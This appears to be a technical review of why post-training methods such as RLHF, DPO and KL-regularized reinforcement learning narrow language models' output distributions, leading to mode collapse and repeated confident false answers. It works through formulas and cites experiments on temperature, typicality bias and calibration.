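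The difference is usually smaller than in the dissertation example. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the first token is *a* with a probability of 0.6 and *b* with a probability of 0.4. The next token is 90% predictable after *a*, while two tokens are equally likely after *b*. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers cuts the share that begin with *b* to 21%, while a token temperature of 0.5 cuts it to 31%. Preference training can sharpen the distribution over whole answers because its reward applies to complete answers.

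### How far apart the logits can be

Even when an answer is a single token, one option can be so much more probable than the others that no practical temperature evens them out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, called GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 times per condition at temperature 1. When they asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and 85 of the numbers never appeared. For a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52% of calls, so the problem is not specific to one number.

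The researchers also told GPT-4o which distribution to follow. When they asked for A with 70% probability and B with 30%, all 200 answers were A. When they swapped the percentages, all 200 were B. The instruction changed which option the model returned but did not produce a mixture. Another prompt asked for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o returned 1 every time.

The sampling software supplies the randomness, so the model only had to give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3.

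Jang and colleagues used the probabilities that OpenAI's programming interface (API) reports to see how far GPT-4o was from doing this. Without the instruction, the gap between the logits of A and B was 6.5 nats, the unit for differences in natural logarithms. With the instruction, it grew to 14.75 nats, so the request for a mixture made the model more certain of one option. If Δ is the gap at temperature 1, the softmax formula gives

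*p*(A) / *p*(B) = exp(Δ / *T*), and therefore *T* = Δ / ln(*p*(A) / *p*(B))

The requested ratio of A to B is 0.7 / 0.3, whose natural logarithm is 0.847. To produce that ratio from a gap of 14 nats, the temperature would have to be 14 / 0.847 = 16.5, hence Jang and colleagues' figure of nearly 17. The API allows at most 2. B has a probability of about one in 1.2 million at temperature 1 and one in 1,100 at temperature 2. Even at temperature 2, there would be an 83% chance that all 200 answers were A.

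The gap also varies between prompts, so no single temperature would correct it for all of them. The last column of the table gives the result of the same formula for the two most likely options for each target.

| Requested distribution | Gap between the top two options | Temperature needed for the requested ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.75 nats | 7.3 |
| 70%, 30% | 14.75 nats | 17.4 |
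| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | more than 16 nats | more than 55 |
| 50%, 50% | 9.21 nats | no finite temperature |

Allowing higher temperatures would not solve the problem, because temperature affects every token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 30 nats below A's. At temperature 1, their combined probability is negligible. At 16.5, A and B have the right ratio to each other, but together they make up less than one ten-thousandth of the total probability, so almost every answer would be an irrelevant token.

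Newer models varied in how severely they collapsed, so GPT-4o's severe collapse is not a fixed property of language models. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned 42 in 91%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was much closer to random. Its most common answer, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls, and it used 59 different numbers, though 200 fair draws would produce about 87. For the 70/30 target, it returned the more likely option in 77% of calls. However, when it had to choose evenly among five numbers, it returned one of them 46% of the time instead of 20%.

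These experiments cover tasks in which the right output is a distribution, and Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from their claims. The experiments show how much probability a model can put on one option without good reason, but not how often this happens with false facts.

### Base models, tuned models and the stages between them

Jang and colleagues compared three open base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see where the gap comes from. They asked each model to follow five stated distributions, with 200 calls per distribution at temperature 1. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target, where 0 is a perfect match.

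| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good samplers either, and all three did badly on the two targets that gave five options uneven probabilities. Tuning reduced Llama's distance from the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02, but the average distance across tasks rose in all three families, including Mistral, whose developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF.

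OLMo-2 7B allows a closer look because its developers released the model after each stage of training.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

The error rose at every stage, by about the same amount in the first two and by less in the last. Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone. More training does not always increase the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was made by further pretraining the Qwen base model on other text, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

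The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts, while the tuned models received the request in their usual chat format, which weakens the comparison. A further experiment used the same prompt throughout. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, then added different proportions of this change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. OLMo-2 showed the same overall rise, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. Since the prompt was constant and the temperature was always 1, the change in the weights must have caused the difference.

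### What a high temperature costs

Wu and Farnia found that, given the same opening tokens, OLMo's continuations had the same entropy as the originals at a temperature of about 1.9. At that temperature, 93% of the generated text fell within the estimated range of the real continuations, a measure called precision, compared with 100% of the training text. A separate language model also gave the generated text a lower probability than the real text, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94 compared with 4.68.

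The added variety therefore included text that did not belong there. Wu and Farnia's own method, which generates ten candidates and gives more weight to the neglected ones, had a precision of 98%, but its output was more predictable than the real text, with a score of 3.71 from the separate model. The OLMo model in this experiment is a base model, so the temperature of 1.9 is not a recommendation for assistants.

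Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why such a cost is hard to avoid. They use precision for the share of a model's output that is acceptable and recall for how much of the acceptable range the model covers. Let *V* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *L* the length of an answer in tokens, |*S*| the number of acceptable answers of that length and *Z* the largest difference between any two logits at the same position. They prove that at temperature *T*

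precision ≤ (|*S*| / *V*^*L*) × exp(*ZL* / *T*)

The fraction is the share of all possible token strings that are acceptable, which is tiny because most strings are nonsense. As the temperature rises, the exponential falls towards 1, and the limit on precision falls towards that share. A similar formula limits recall, because an acceptable answer is covered only to the extent that the model gives it enough probability.

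Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 100 of them are acceptable at each position, and *Z* is 20. The formula gives no useful limit at temperature 1 or 2, since the result is above 1. At temperature 3, at most 79% of one-token answers can be acceptable. For 20-token answers, the limit is less than 1%, because one unacceptable token makes the whole answer unacceptable.

This limit does not describe moderate temperatures, so Verine and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that gives too little probability to some acceptable tokens at one position and some probability to unacceptable tokens at another. Raising the temperature first makes the neglected acceptable tokens more likely, and recall can rise. Beyond some point, the unacceptable tokens gain more, and recall falls, eventually below its value at temperature 1. A small model trained to write multiplication problems showed this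 rise and fall. When Llama 3.1 models wrote programs for coding contests, and when other models wrote stories, recall improved little or not at all before it declined. The researchers conclude that raising the temperature works better if the model has already been trained to cover a wide range.

Their choice of measure can make the benefit look larger than it is. For programs, precision is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt, and recall is the additional share it solves at least once in 100 attempts. When they fine-tuned OLMo 1B on simple Python problems, recall rose from 37% at temperature 1 to 47% at 1.6, but precision fell from 42% to 20%. Together they give the total share of problems solved within 100 attempts, which fell from about 79% to 67%, so the extra variety did not make up for the lower precision.

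### When a higher temperature is enough

Raising the temperature does help in many cases. Liu's single-cluster rate fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, so the answers to some questions gained a second meaning. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that variety among 15 samples grew as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that the same increase in token uncertainty went with nearly three times as large an increase in variety of meaning in fine-tuned models as in base models. When a tuned model is uncertain about the next token, the choice is therefore more likely to affect what the answer means than in a base model.

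But tuned models often have so little uncertainty that raising the temperature adds little variety. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) found that instruction-tuned Qwen models had significantly lower semantic entropy than the base versions when writing comments on news stories. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion polls as people with different backgrounds, 57 of 100 combinations of person and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls at temperature 1. On 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the average distance from real survey results only from 0.479 to 0.463. Per unit of added entropy, the higher temperature improved accuracy almost as much as varying the prompt did, but it added much less entropy.

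A higher temperature is enough if a low setting caused the narrowing, and it can be enough if the model still gives the alternatives a reasonable probability. If two options differ by 2 nats in log probability at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the probability of the less likely one from 12% to 21%, which is easy to notice in a few dozen samples. The risk of nonsense is lower when the software accepts only a fixed list of answers, or when a program can check each attempt and discard the failures.

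Raising the temperature is less suitable for exposing a false claim. If the log-probability gap between an invented date and the alternative is 14 nats, ten samples at temperature 2 have about a 1% chance of including the alternative. A different date that appears at such a high temperature may be noise, because the same setting can make a model give wrong dates for events it usually gets right.

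## Why post-training narrows the distribution

Post-training can narrow a model's output even when it works as intended. The usual objective balances reward against distance from the reference model, and its optimal solution is often far narrower than the starting distribution. Researchers disagree about how much this objective, human raters' preferences and the examples in supervised fine-tuning each contribute to the narrowing in real models.

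### The best solution to the training objective

Let *p*₀(*y*) be the reference model's probability for a complete answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the trained model's probability and *r*(*y*) the reward. The usual objective is to find the *p* that maximises

average reward under *p* − β × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀), where KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here from the trained model to the reference model, and β sets the cost of moving away. The solution, *q*, is the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

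*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

β ln *Z* − β × KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first term does not depend on *p*, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when *p* equals *q*, so the objective is highest there.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked whether *q* is itself diverse. They compared two answers, so that *Z* cancels:

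*q*(*y*₁) / *q*(*y*₂) = (*p*₀(*y*₁) / *p*₀(*y*₂)) × exp((*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)) / β)

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.1, the better-rewarded answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At 0.01 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³. This happens even if the reward does not track truth. If a reward model scores one invented dissertation title slightly above another because it sounds more scholarly, a small β is enough to make that title almost certain.

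If a program instead gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, the exponential is the same for all correct answers, so the ratios between their probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. Suppose the reference model assigns 60% probability to one correct answer, 4% to another, and the remaining 36% to wrong answers. Ideal training with a small β removes the wrong answers and leaves the two correct ones at about 94% and 6%. Their ratio is still 15 to 1, as it would be for any β.

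When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely after training. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model gives an answer with a reward of 0.75 a log probability 1.9 higher than that of an answer with a reward of 1. After training, the two are equally likely when β is 0.25 / 1.9, or about 0.13, and the higher-reward answer is more likely only when β is below that value.

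### When training goes further than its optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to randomly generate either 1 or 2. The model earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had already favoured before this training.

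The formula leaves the ratio between 1 and 2 unchanged, so it does not predict this outcome, and the path of training must explain the rest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Answers that are already common receive more of the learning signal because the model produces them more often during training, which makes them more common still.

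A simplified model with one logit per answer shows the size of this effect. Each step of ordinary gradient training, without the penalty, changes an answer's logit in proportion to

*p*(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − average reward)

In the example with probabilities of 60%, 4% and 36%, the average reward is 0.64. The common correct answer gets a push of 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216, and the rare one gets 0.04 × 0.36 = 0.014, so the ratio between their probabilities grows even though the two are equally good. The KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but a small β weakens this correction, and the rare answer may disappear from the training samples first.

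This drift can be avoided. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained a toy model with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. With any KL penalty above zero, the model kept choosing actions from both groups.

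In the same toy setting, self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every penalty strength. This method gives a copy of the model a correct answer, then uses the copy to score the model's other attempts token by token. Common solutions are more likely to be used as that answer, and attempts that resemble it score higher. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that even the ideal result can widen the gap between two equally correct answers. How much the distribution narrows therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the rewards.

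### Why a different penalty is not a simple cure

The penalty in the usual objective is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's own answers, so it increases relatively little when the trained model stops giving an answer that the reference model sometimes gave. Forward KL, written KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite if the trained model gives any of them zero probability. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering". Lambert uses this distinction to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL towards its training examples.

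The distinction suggests that reverse KL causes the collapse and forward KL would prevent it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to a reverse KL that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the right choice of divergence a powerful tool for keeping models diverse.

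GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook picture comes from fitting distributions that are too simple for their target. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so it has to cover one peak or stretch across both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, and either divergence is then zero only at an exact match. What matters is the shape of the target, and a forward-KL penalty changes the target to

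*q*(*y*) = β *p*₀(*y*) / (Λ − *r*(*y*))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their probabilities again keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

When rewards differ, forward KL favors the better-rewarded answer less strongly than reverse KL does, but it can still produce a narrow distribution. If the two equally likely answers have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β is 0.001, forward KL gives the better-rewarded answer 99.5% of the probability. The ratio is about 200 to 1, compared with more than 10⁴³ to 1 under reverse KL, yet ten samples would still all give the same answer about 95% of the time. With β at 0.1, the choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters, since the better-rewarded answer gets 71% under forward KL and 73% under reverse KL.

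Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar limit for KL and for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. If the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. Keeping more variety can also hurt performance. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics did better with reverse KL than with forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful.

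Forward KL may still help in practice despite these results. A less extreme optimum and a slower approach to it may both preserve variety in a training run of ordinary length. But the model may still miss some modes, even though forward KL is called "mode-covering".

### How a taste for familiar text breaks ties

If several answers are equally good, the formula does not change their relative probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people seldom rate such answers equally because they prefer familiar text. They call this preference typicality bias, and base the claim on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

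A base model's log-likelihood for a text is a rough measure of how typical the text is. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into the answer's true merit and a bonus for typicality:

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α ln *p*₀(*y*)

They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

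*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp((*r*_true(*y*) + α ln *p*₀(*y*)) / β)

The exponential of (α/β) ln *p*₀(*y*) is *p*₀(*y*) raised to the power α/β, so the expression simplifies to

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*_true(*y*) / β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1. The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so among them the exponent sharpens the distribution over whole answers. Typicality bias creates small differences in reward, and a small β magnifies them.

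To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and found that the more likely answer also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07.

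Suppose a model gives four equally good answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. If α is 0.57, the exponent 1 + α/β is 6.7 when β is 0.1 and 20 when β is 0.03.

| | Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| Answer D | 0.15 | 0.002 | less than 0.000001 |
| Chance that ten samples all give A | 0.003% | 4% | 64% |

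Answer A started only slightly ahead of answer B and is no better. The same could happen with four invented dissertation titles. A rater who cannot tell that they are false has no factual basis for preferring one, so the most familiar-sounding title has the advantage.

These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for an answer of *n* tokens, a bonus of α on the average equals a bonus of α/*n* on the total, and the exponent becomes 1 + α/(*n*β). If the four answers were each 100 tokens long, a β of 0.1 would give an exponent of only 1.057 and raise answer A's probability from 0.35 to about 0.36. The effect also depends on the scale of the reward, since only the ratio of α to β matters.

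The derivation also simplifies by using one model as both the reference model and the source of the fitted likelihoods. In practice, the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, while the likelihoods come from base models. If the two models favour different answers, the bonus does not simply raise the reference distribution to a power, and it may even make a less likely answer more common.

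The HelpSteer result is evidence that raters prefer likelier text, but it doesn't isolate familiarity as the reason. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give clearer text a higher probability, so some of α could be a preference for better writing. The test also doesn't train a model on the ratings, so it can't show how much of the collapse in an assistant comes from typicality bias.

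### The margin in DPO

DPO offers another possible route to excessive confidence. For a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, define the margin as

*m* = ln(*p*(*y*₊) / *p*₀(*y*₊)) − ln(*p*(*y*₋) / *p*₀(*y*₋))

The margin measures how much training has moved the two answers apart. DPO minimises the loss −ln σ(β*m*), where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*)). The slope of this loss is

−β σ(−β*m*)

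Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that this slope is negative for every finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, however far apart the two answers already are. They argue that DPO therefore drives a model towards certainty even about facts it never learned.

The push to widen the margin weakens as the margin grows. With β at 0.1, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.05 at a margin of 0, 0.027 at 10 and less than 0.001 at 50, so a short training run may end long before the margin becomes extreme. Disagreement among raters also limits the margin. If 80% of raters prefer one answer to another and the data include all their judgements, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β, or about 14. The margin has no limit only when every judgement of a pair favours the same answer, which is always true if the pair was judged just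 once.

The step from training pairs to unseen facts is the weakest part of the argument. The loss acts only on the answers in its pairs, and the margin between them can widen because the rejected answer becomes less likely, without the preferred one becoming more likely. To make this step, Huang and colleagues assume that a model without the relevant knowledge lowers the loss by enlarging its final logits. That would make the model more confident in general, but the proof does not establish that training enlarges the logits in this way.

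Their experiments provide some evidence that it can. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs and tested it on 22,267 factual questions, only one of which overlapped with the training data. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The margin in the table is the gap between the top two logits for the answer's first token.

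| Passes through the preference data | First-token margin | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 1,630 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 3.92 | 1,890 | 46.8% |
| 5 | 4.12 | 2,045 | 45.8% |
| 8 | 4.38 | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 4.51 | 2,137 | 42.9% |

Repeated DPO training on one set of pairs widened the margins on unrelated questions. The model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, and the first pass added only 15. Most of the increase came from repeating the same pairs, which also made the model less accurate and may have damaged it in other ways. Between the eighth and tenth passes, confident errors fell while the margin kept growing, so a wider margin does not always mean more confident errors.

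DPO with a capped margin produced fewer confident errors, which suggests that the margin helps cause them. However, Qwen3-8B's margins showed no runaway growth under ordinary DPO. The slope of the loss is the same for every model, so the loss alone cannot explain why Mistral's margins grew and Qwen's did not.

### Which stage is to blame

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) lists this result among many similar findings. Later studies traced the loss to different stages. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite one that found diversity in story writing fell most at DPO, another that traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage, and a third that traced the loss in reasoning to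 supervised fine-tuning.

The stage that looks worst can depend on the measure used. Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through Tülu 3, a post-training recipe whose developers released a version of the model from each stage. The last column below shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Stage | First-token entropy (nats) | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
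|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.63 | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 1.94 | 852 | 13% |

Entropy fell most during supervised fine-tuning, which also produced the largest relative increase in confident errors, quadrupling them. DPO added the most confident errors in absolute terms. Most confident answers were correct at every stage, but a high probability became a less reliable sign that an answer was true.

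In a second series of models, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is misleading because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" and "official" pulled its average probability below the 95% threshold. Its first-token entropy had already fallen by 37%, and with a threshold of 80%, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

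Both series apply the stages in a fixed order, as did the OLMo-2 models in which Jang and colleagues found about equal increases in error from fine-tuning and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues had a better comparison because the developers of Olmo 3 trained one 7-billion-parameter base model in several ways:

- The Think models first learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
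- The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. They then had the same two later stages.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the samples differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

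| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same method had very different effects in different lineages. DPO removed little variety from the Think models, which had little left, and much more from the Instruct models. Supervised fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it. The Instruct figure of −38 is a net loss, because fine-tuning began with a model that had already lost 62% and brought back 24 points.

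Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data affects when and how sharply diversity falls. They suspect that the two-teacher dataset in particular reduces diversity, since a model trained to imitate two similar writers has a narrow range of outputs to learn. But the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of tasks, and the Instruct models had more training in total. Despite these differences, both lineages ended with about the same diversity.

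When the Think models were made to skip their chain of reasoning and answer directly, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and by 32 on one set of programming problems, but diversity stayed about the same on nearly all tasks. The narrowing was therefore in the models' weights rather than an effect of writing out the reasoning.

A base model's samples differ partly because many are wrong, so some of the diversity lost in post-training consists of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop in diversity remained on mathematics tasks, 83% on a test of following precise instructions, and less than 10% on one programming test. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so these figures include some narrowing from the sampling settings.

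Reinforcement learning can sharply reduce a model's variety on a particular task. On the grade-school problems, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct lineage removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's. The RL-Zero models seem to have kept most of their variety, but they also changed less in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of the same problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model, and a model that stays close to its starting point can be expected to keep most of its variety.

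Olmo 3's Think models became slightly more diverse during reinforcement learning, even though it used no KL penalty (β = 0). With β at zero, the formula for the optimum leaves only the answers with the highest reward. But that formula describes the end of perfect training, and real runs stop well before it, so the starting model and the length of training may matter as much as the objective.

### What would separate the explanations

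All of these factors could narrow a single model's distribution. To estimate how much each contributes, researchers would have to change one at a time.

For supervised fine-tuning, researchers could train several copies of one base model on the same prompts, with the same number of examples and the same answer length, and vary only how many people or models wrote the answers. If narrow examples are to blame, the models' outputs should become more varied as the number of writers increases. Using one base model would avoid the main weakness of the Think and Instruct comparison, in which one lineage began with a model from the other.

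If typicality bias causes the sharpening, preference training should multiply the logarithm of the probability ratio between any two equally good answers by 1 + α/β. Researchers could select preference pairs so that the less typical answer is preferred in half of them, which would bring α close to zero. If the sharpening persists, typicality bias is not its main cause. Repeating the training with several values of β would test whether the sharpening depends on β as the formula predicts.

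Tasks with several correct answers that earn exactly equal rewards would test whether the path of training matters. The optimum leaves the ratios between these answers' probabilities unchanged, so any widening of those ratios must come from the learning process. The experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 already has this design, but it covers only one small model and one artificial task.

Researchers could test why margins widen under DPO by comparing it with the same number of steps of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. If only DPO widens the margins on facts absent from the training data, the comparison between preferred and rejected answers causes the widening. If both methods do, further training of either kind may be enough to widen them. Researchers could also start DPO from models with different amounts of remaining variety, because its effect in Olmo 3 depended heavily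 on how much variety fine-tuning had left.

All these experiments would need to measure correct and incorrect answers separately, because a training stage can reduce entropy by the same amount whether it removes scattered errors or makes the model converge on one false answer.

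## How a narrowed distribution repeats the same false claim

A model that has lost variety is not necessarily wrong more often than before, but it may repeat the same false answer. The argument that post-training leads to such repeated falsehoods has four premises:

1. When a base model has not learned a fact, it spreads its guesses over several answers.
2. Raters or reward models cannot tell which of the guesses is true, so the reward does not favour the true one.
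3. Training sharpens the distribution over the guesses.
4. The most likely guess is sometimes false.

If all four conditions hold for a question, the trained model gives the same false answer in most or all of its samples. Researchers use the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that recurs with the same meaning in every sample.

Suppose the four answers from the discussion of typicality bias, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, are guesses at a dissertation title, and the most likely one, A, is false. Sharpening with an exponent of 20 raises A's probability to 0.956. The chance that ten samples all give A rises from about 0.00003 to 0.64, although the model has received no new evidence for A.

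Sharpening can even look like an improvement to a developer who tests the model with one sample per question. Suppose the model faces many questions with this spread and its original probabilities are well calibrated, so that A is true for 35% of the questions, B for 30%, and so on. A single sample is right 27.5% of the time before sharpening and 34.8% afterwards, because the sharpened model nearly always gives A, its most probable answer. But if the developer draws ten samples per question, all ten now give A on 64% of the questions, and A is false on 65% of those.

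The premise about raters fails when someone checks which answer is true. If B is the real title and a program rewards it with 1 and the other titles with 0, the formula for the optimum multiplies B's weight by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. B then has more than 99.9% of the probability, and the model repeats a true answer. A rater who looks up the title has a similar effect on that question. But few people check obscure facts, and correcting one dissertation title does not teach the model another. Neither does rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. In Tülu 3, confident errors on factual questions rose during reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

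### Independent samples with correlated errors

A collapsed model's samples for any one question are independent, but over a set of questions, errors in samples of the same question are correlated. If the model gives a false title 95.6% of the time, the second sample has a 95.6% chance of containing it whatever the first one contained. But if someone picks a question at random and the first sample is wrong, the question is probably one the model tends to get wrong, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too.

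Let *e* be the chance that a sample is wrong on a given question, and let *m* be the average of *e* over all questions. Two samples are both wrong with a probability equal to the average of *e*². If they were unrelated across questions, that probability would be *m*². The difference between the two is the variance of *e*. Dividing it by *m*(1 − *m*), the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, gives

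correlation = Var(*e*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Two models can have the same error rate but differ greatly in how correlated their errors are across samples. The table compares three models that are each wrong in 30% of samples and shows how often a majority of 11 samples is wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Correlation | Error rate of a majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of samples are wrong on every question | 0 | 8% |
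| All samples are wrong on 20% of questions, and 12.5% are wrong on the rest | 0.58 | 20% |
| All samples are wrong on 30% of questions, and none on the rest | 1 | 30% |

Voting removes most errors when they are scattered, but none when they always fall on the same questions. In the middle row, it removes almost all the scattered errors, but more votes would not remove the fixed ones.

On the calibrated four-answer questions, sharpening raises the correlation from 0.03 to 0.88 and lowers the error rate from 72.5% to 65.2%. Almost all of the sharpened model's errors are on questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.

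The correlation shows whether samples are wrong together, but not whether they make the same error. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Disagreement like this warns readers of an error, and collapse removes that warning too. If B is the true title in the four-answer example, two samples give the same false title 18.5% of the time before sharpening and 91% of the time afterwards.

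### Do base models really spread their guesses?

The argument depends on base models being uncertain when they are likely to be wrong. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this with trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They showed each model five worked examples, asked a question and drew 50 samples at temperature 1. They reduced each answer to a short form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of samples with the most common meaning as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that meaning was correct.

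These experiments, more than 650 in all, covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. A well-calibrated model can still repeat a falsehood, but of the answers it gives in 95% of its samples, only about one in twenty should be wrong.

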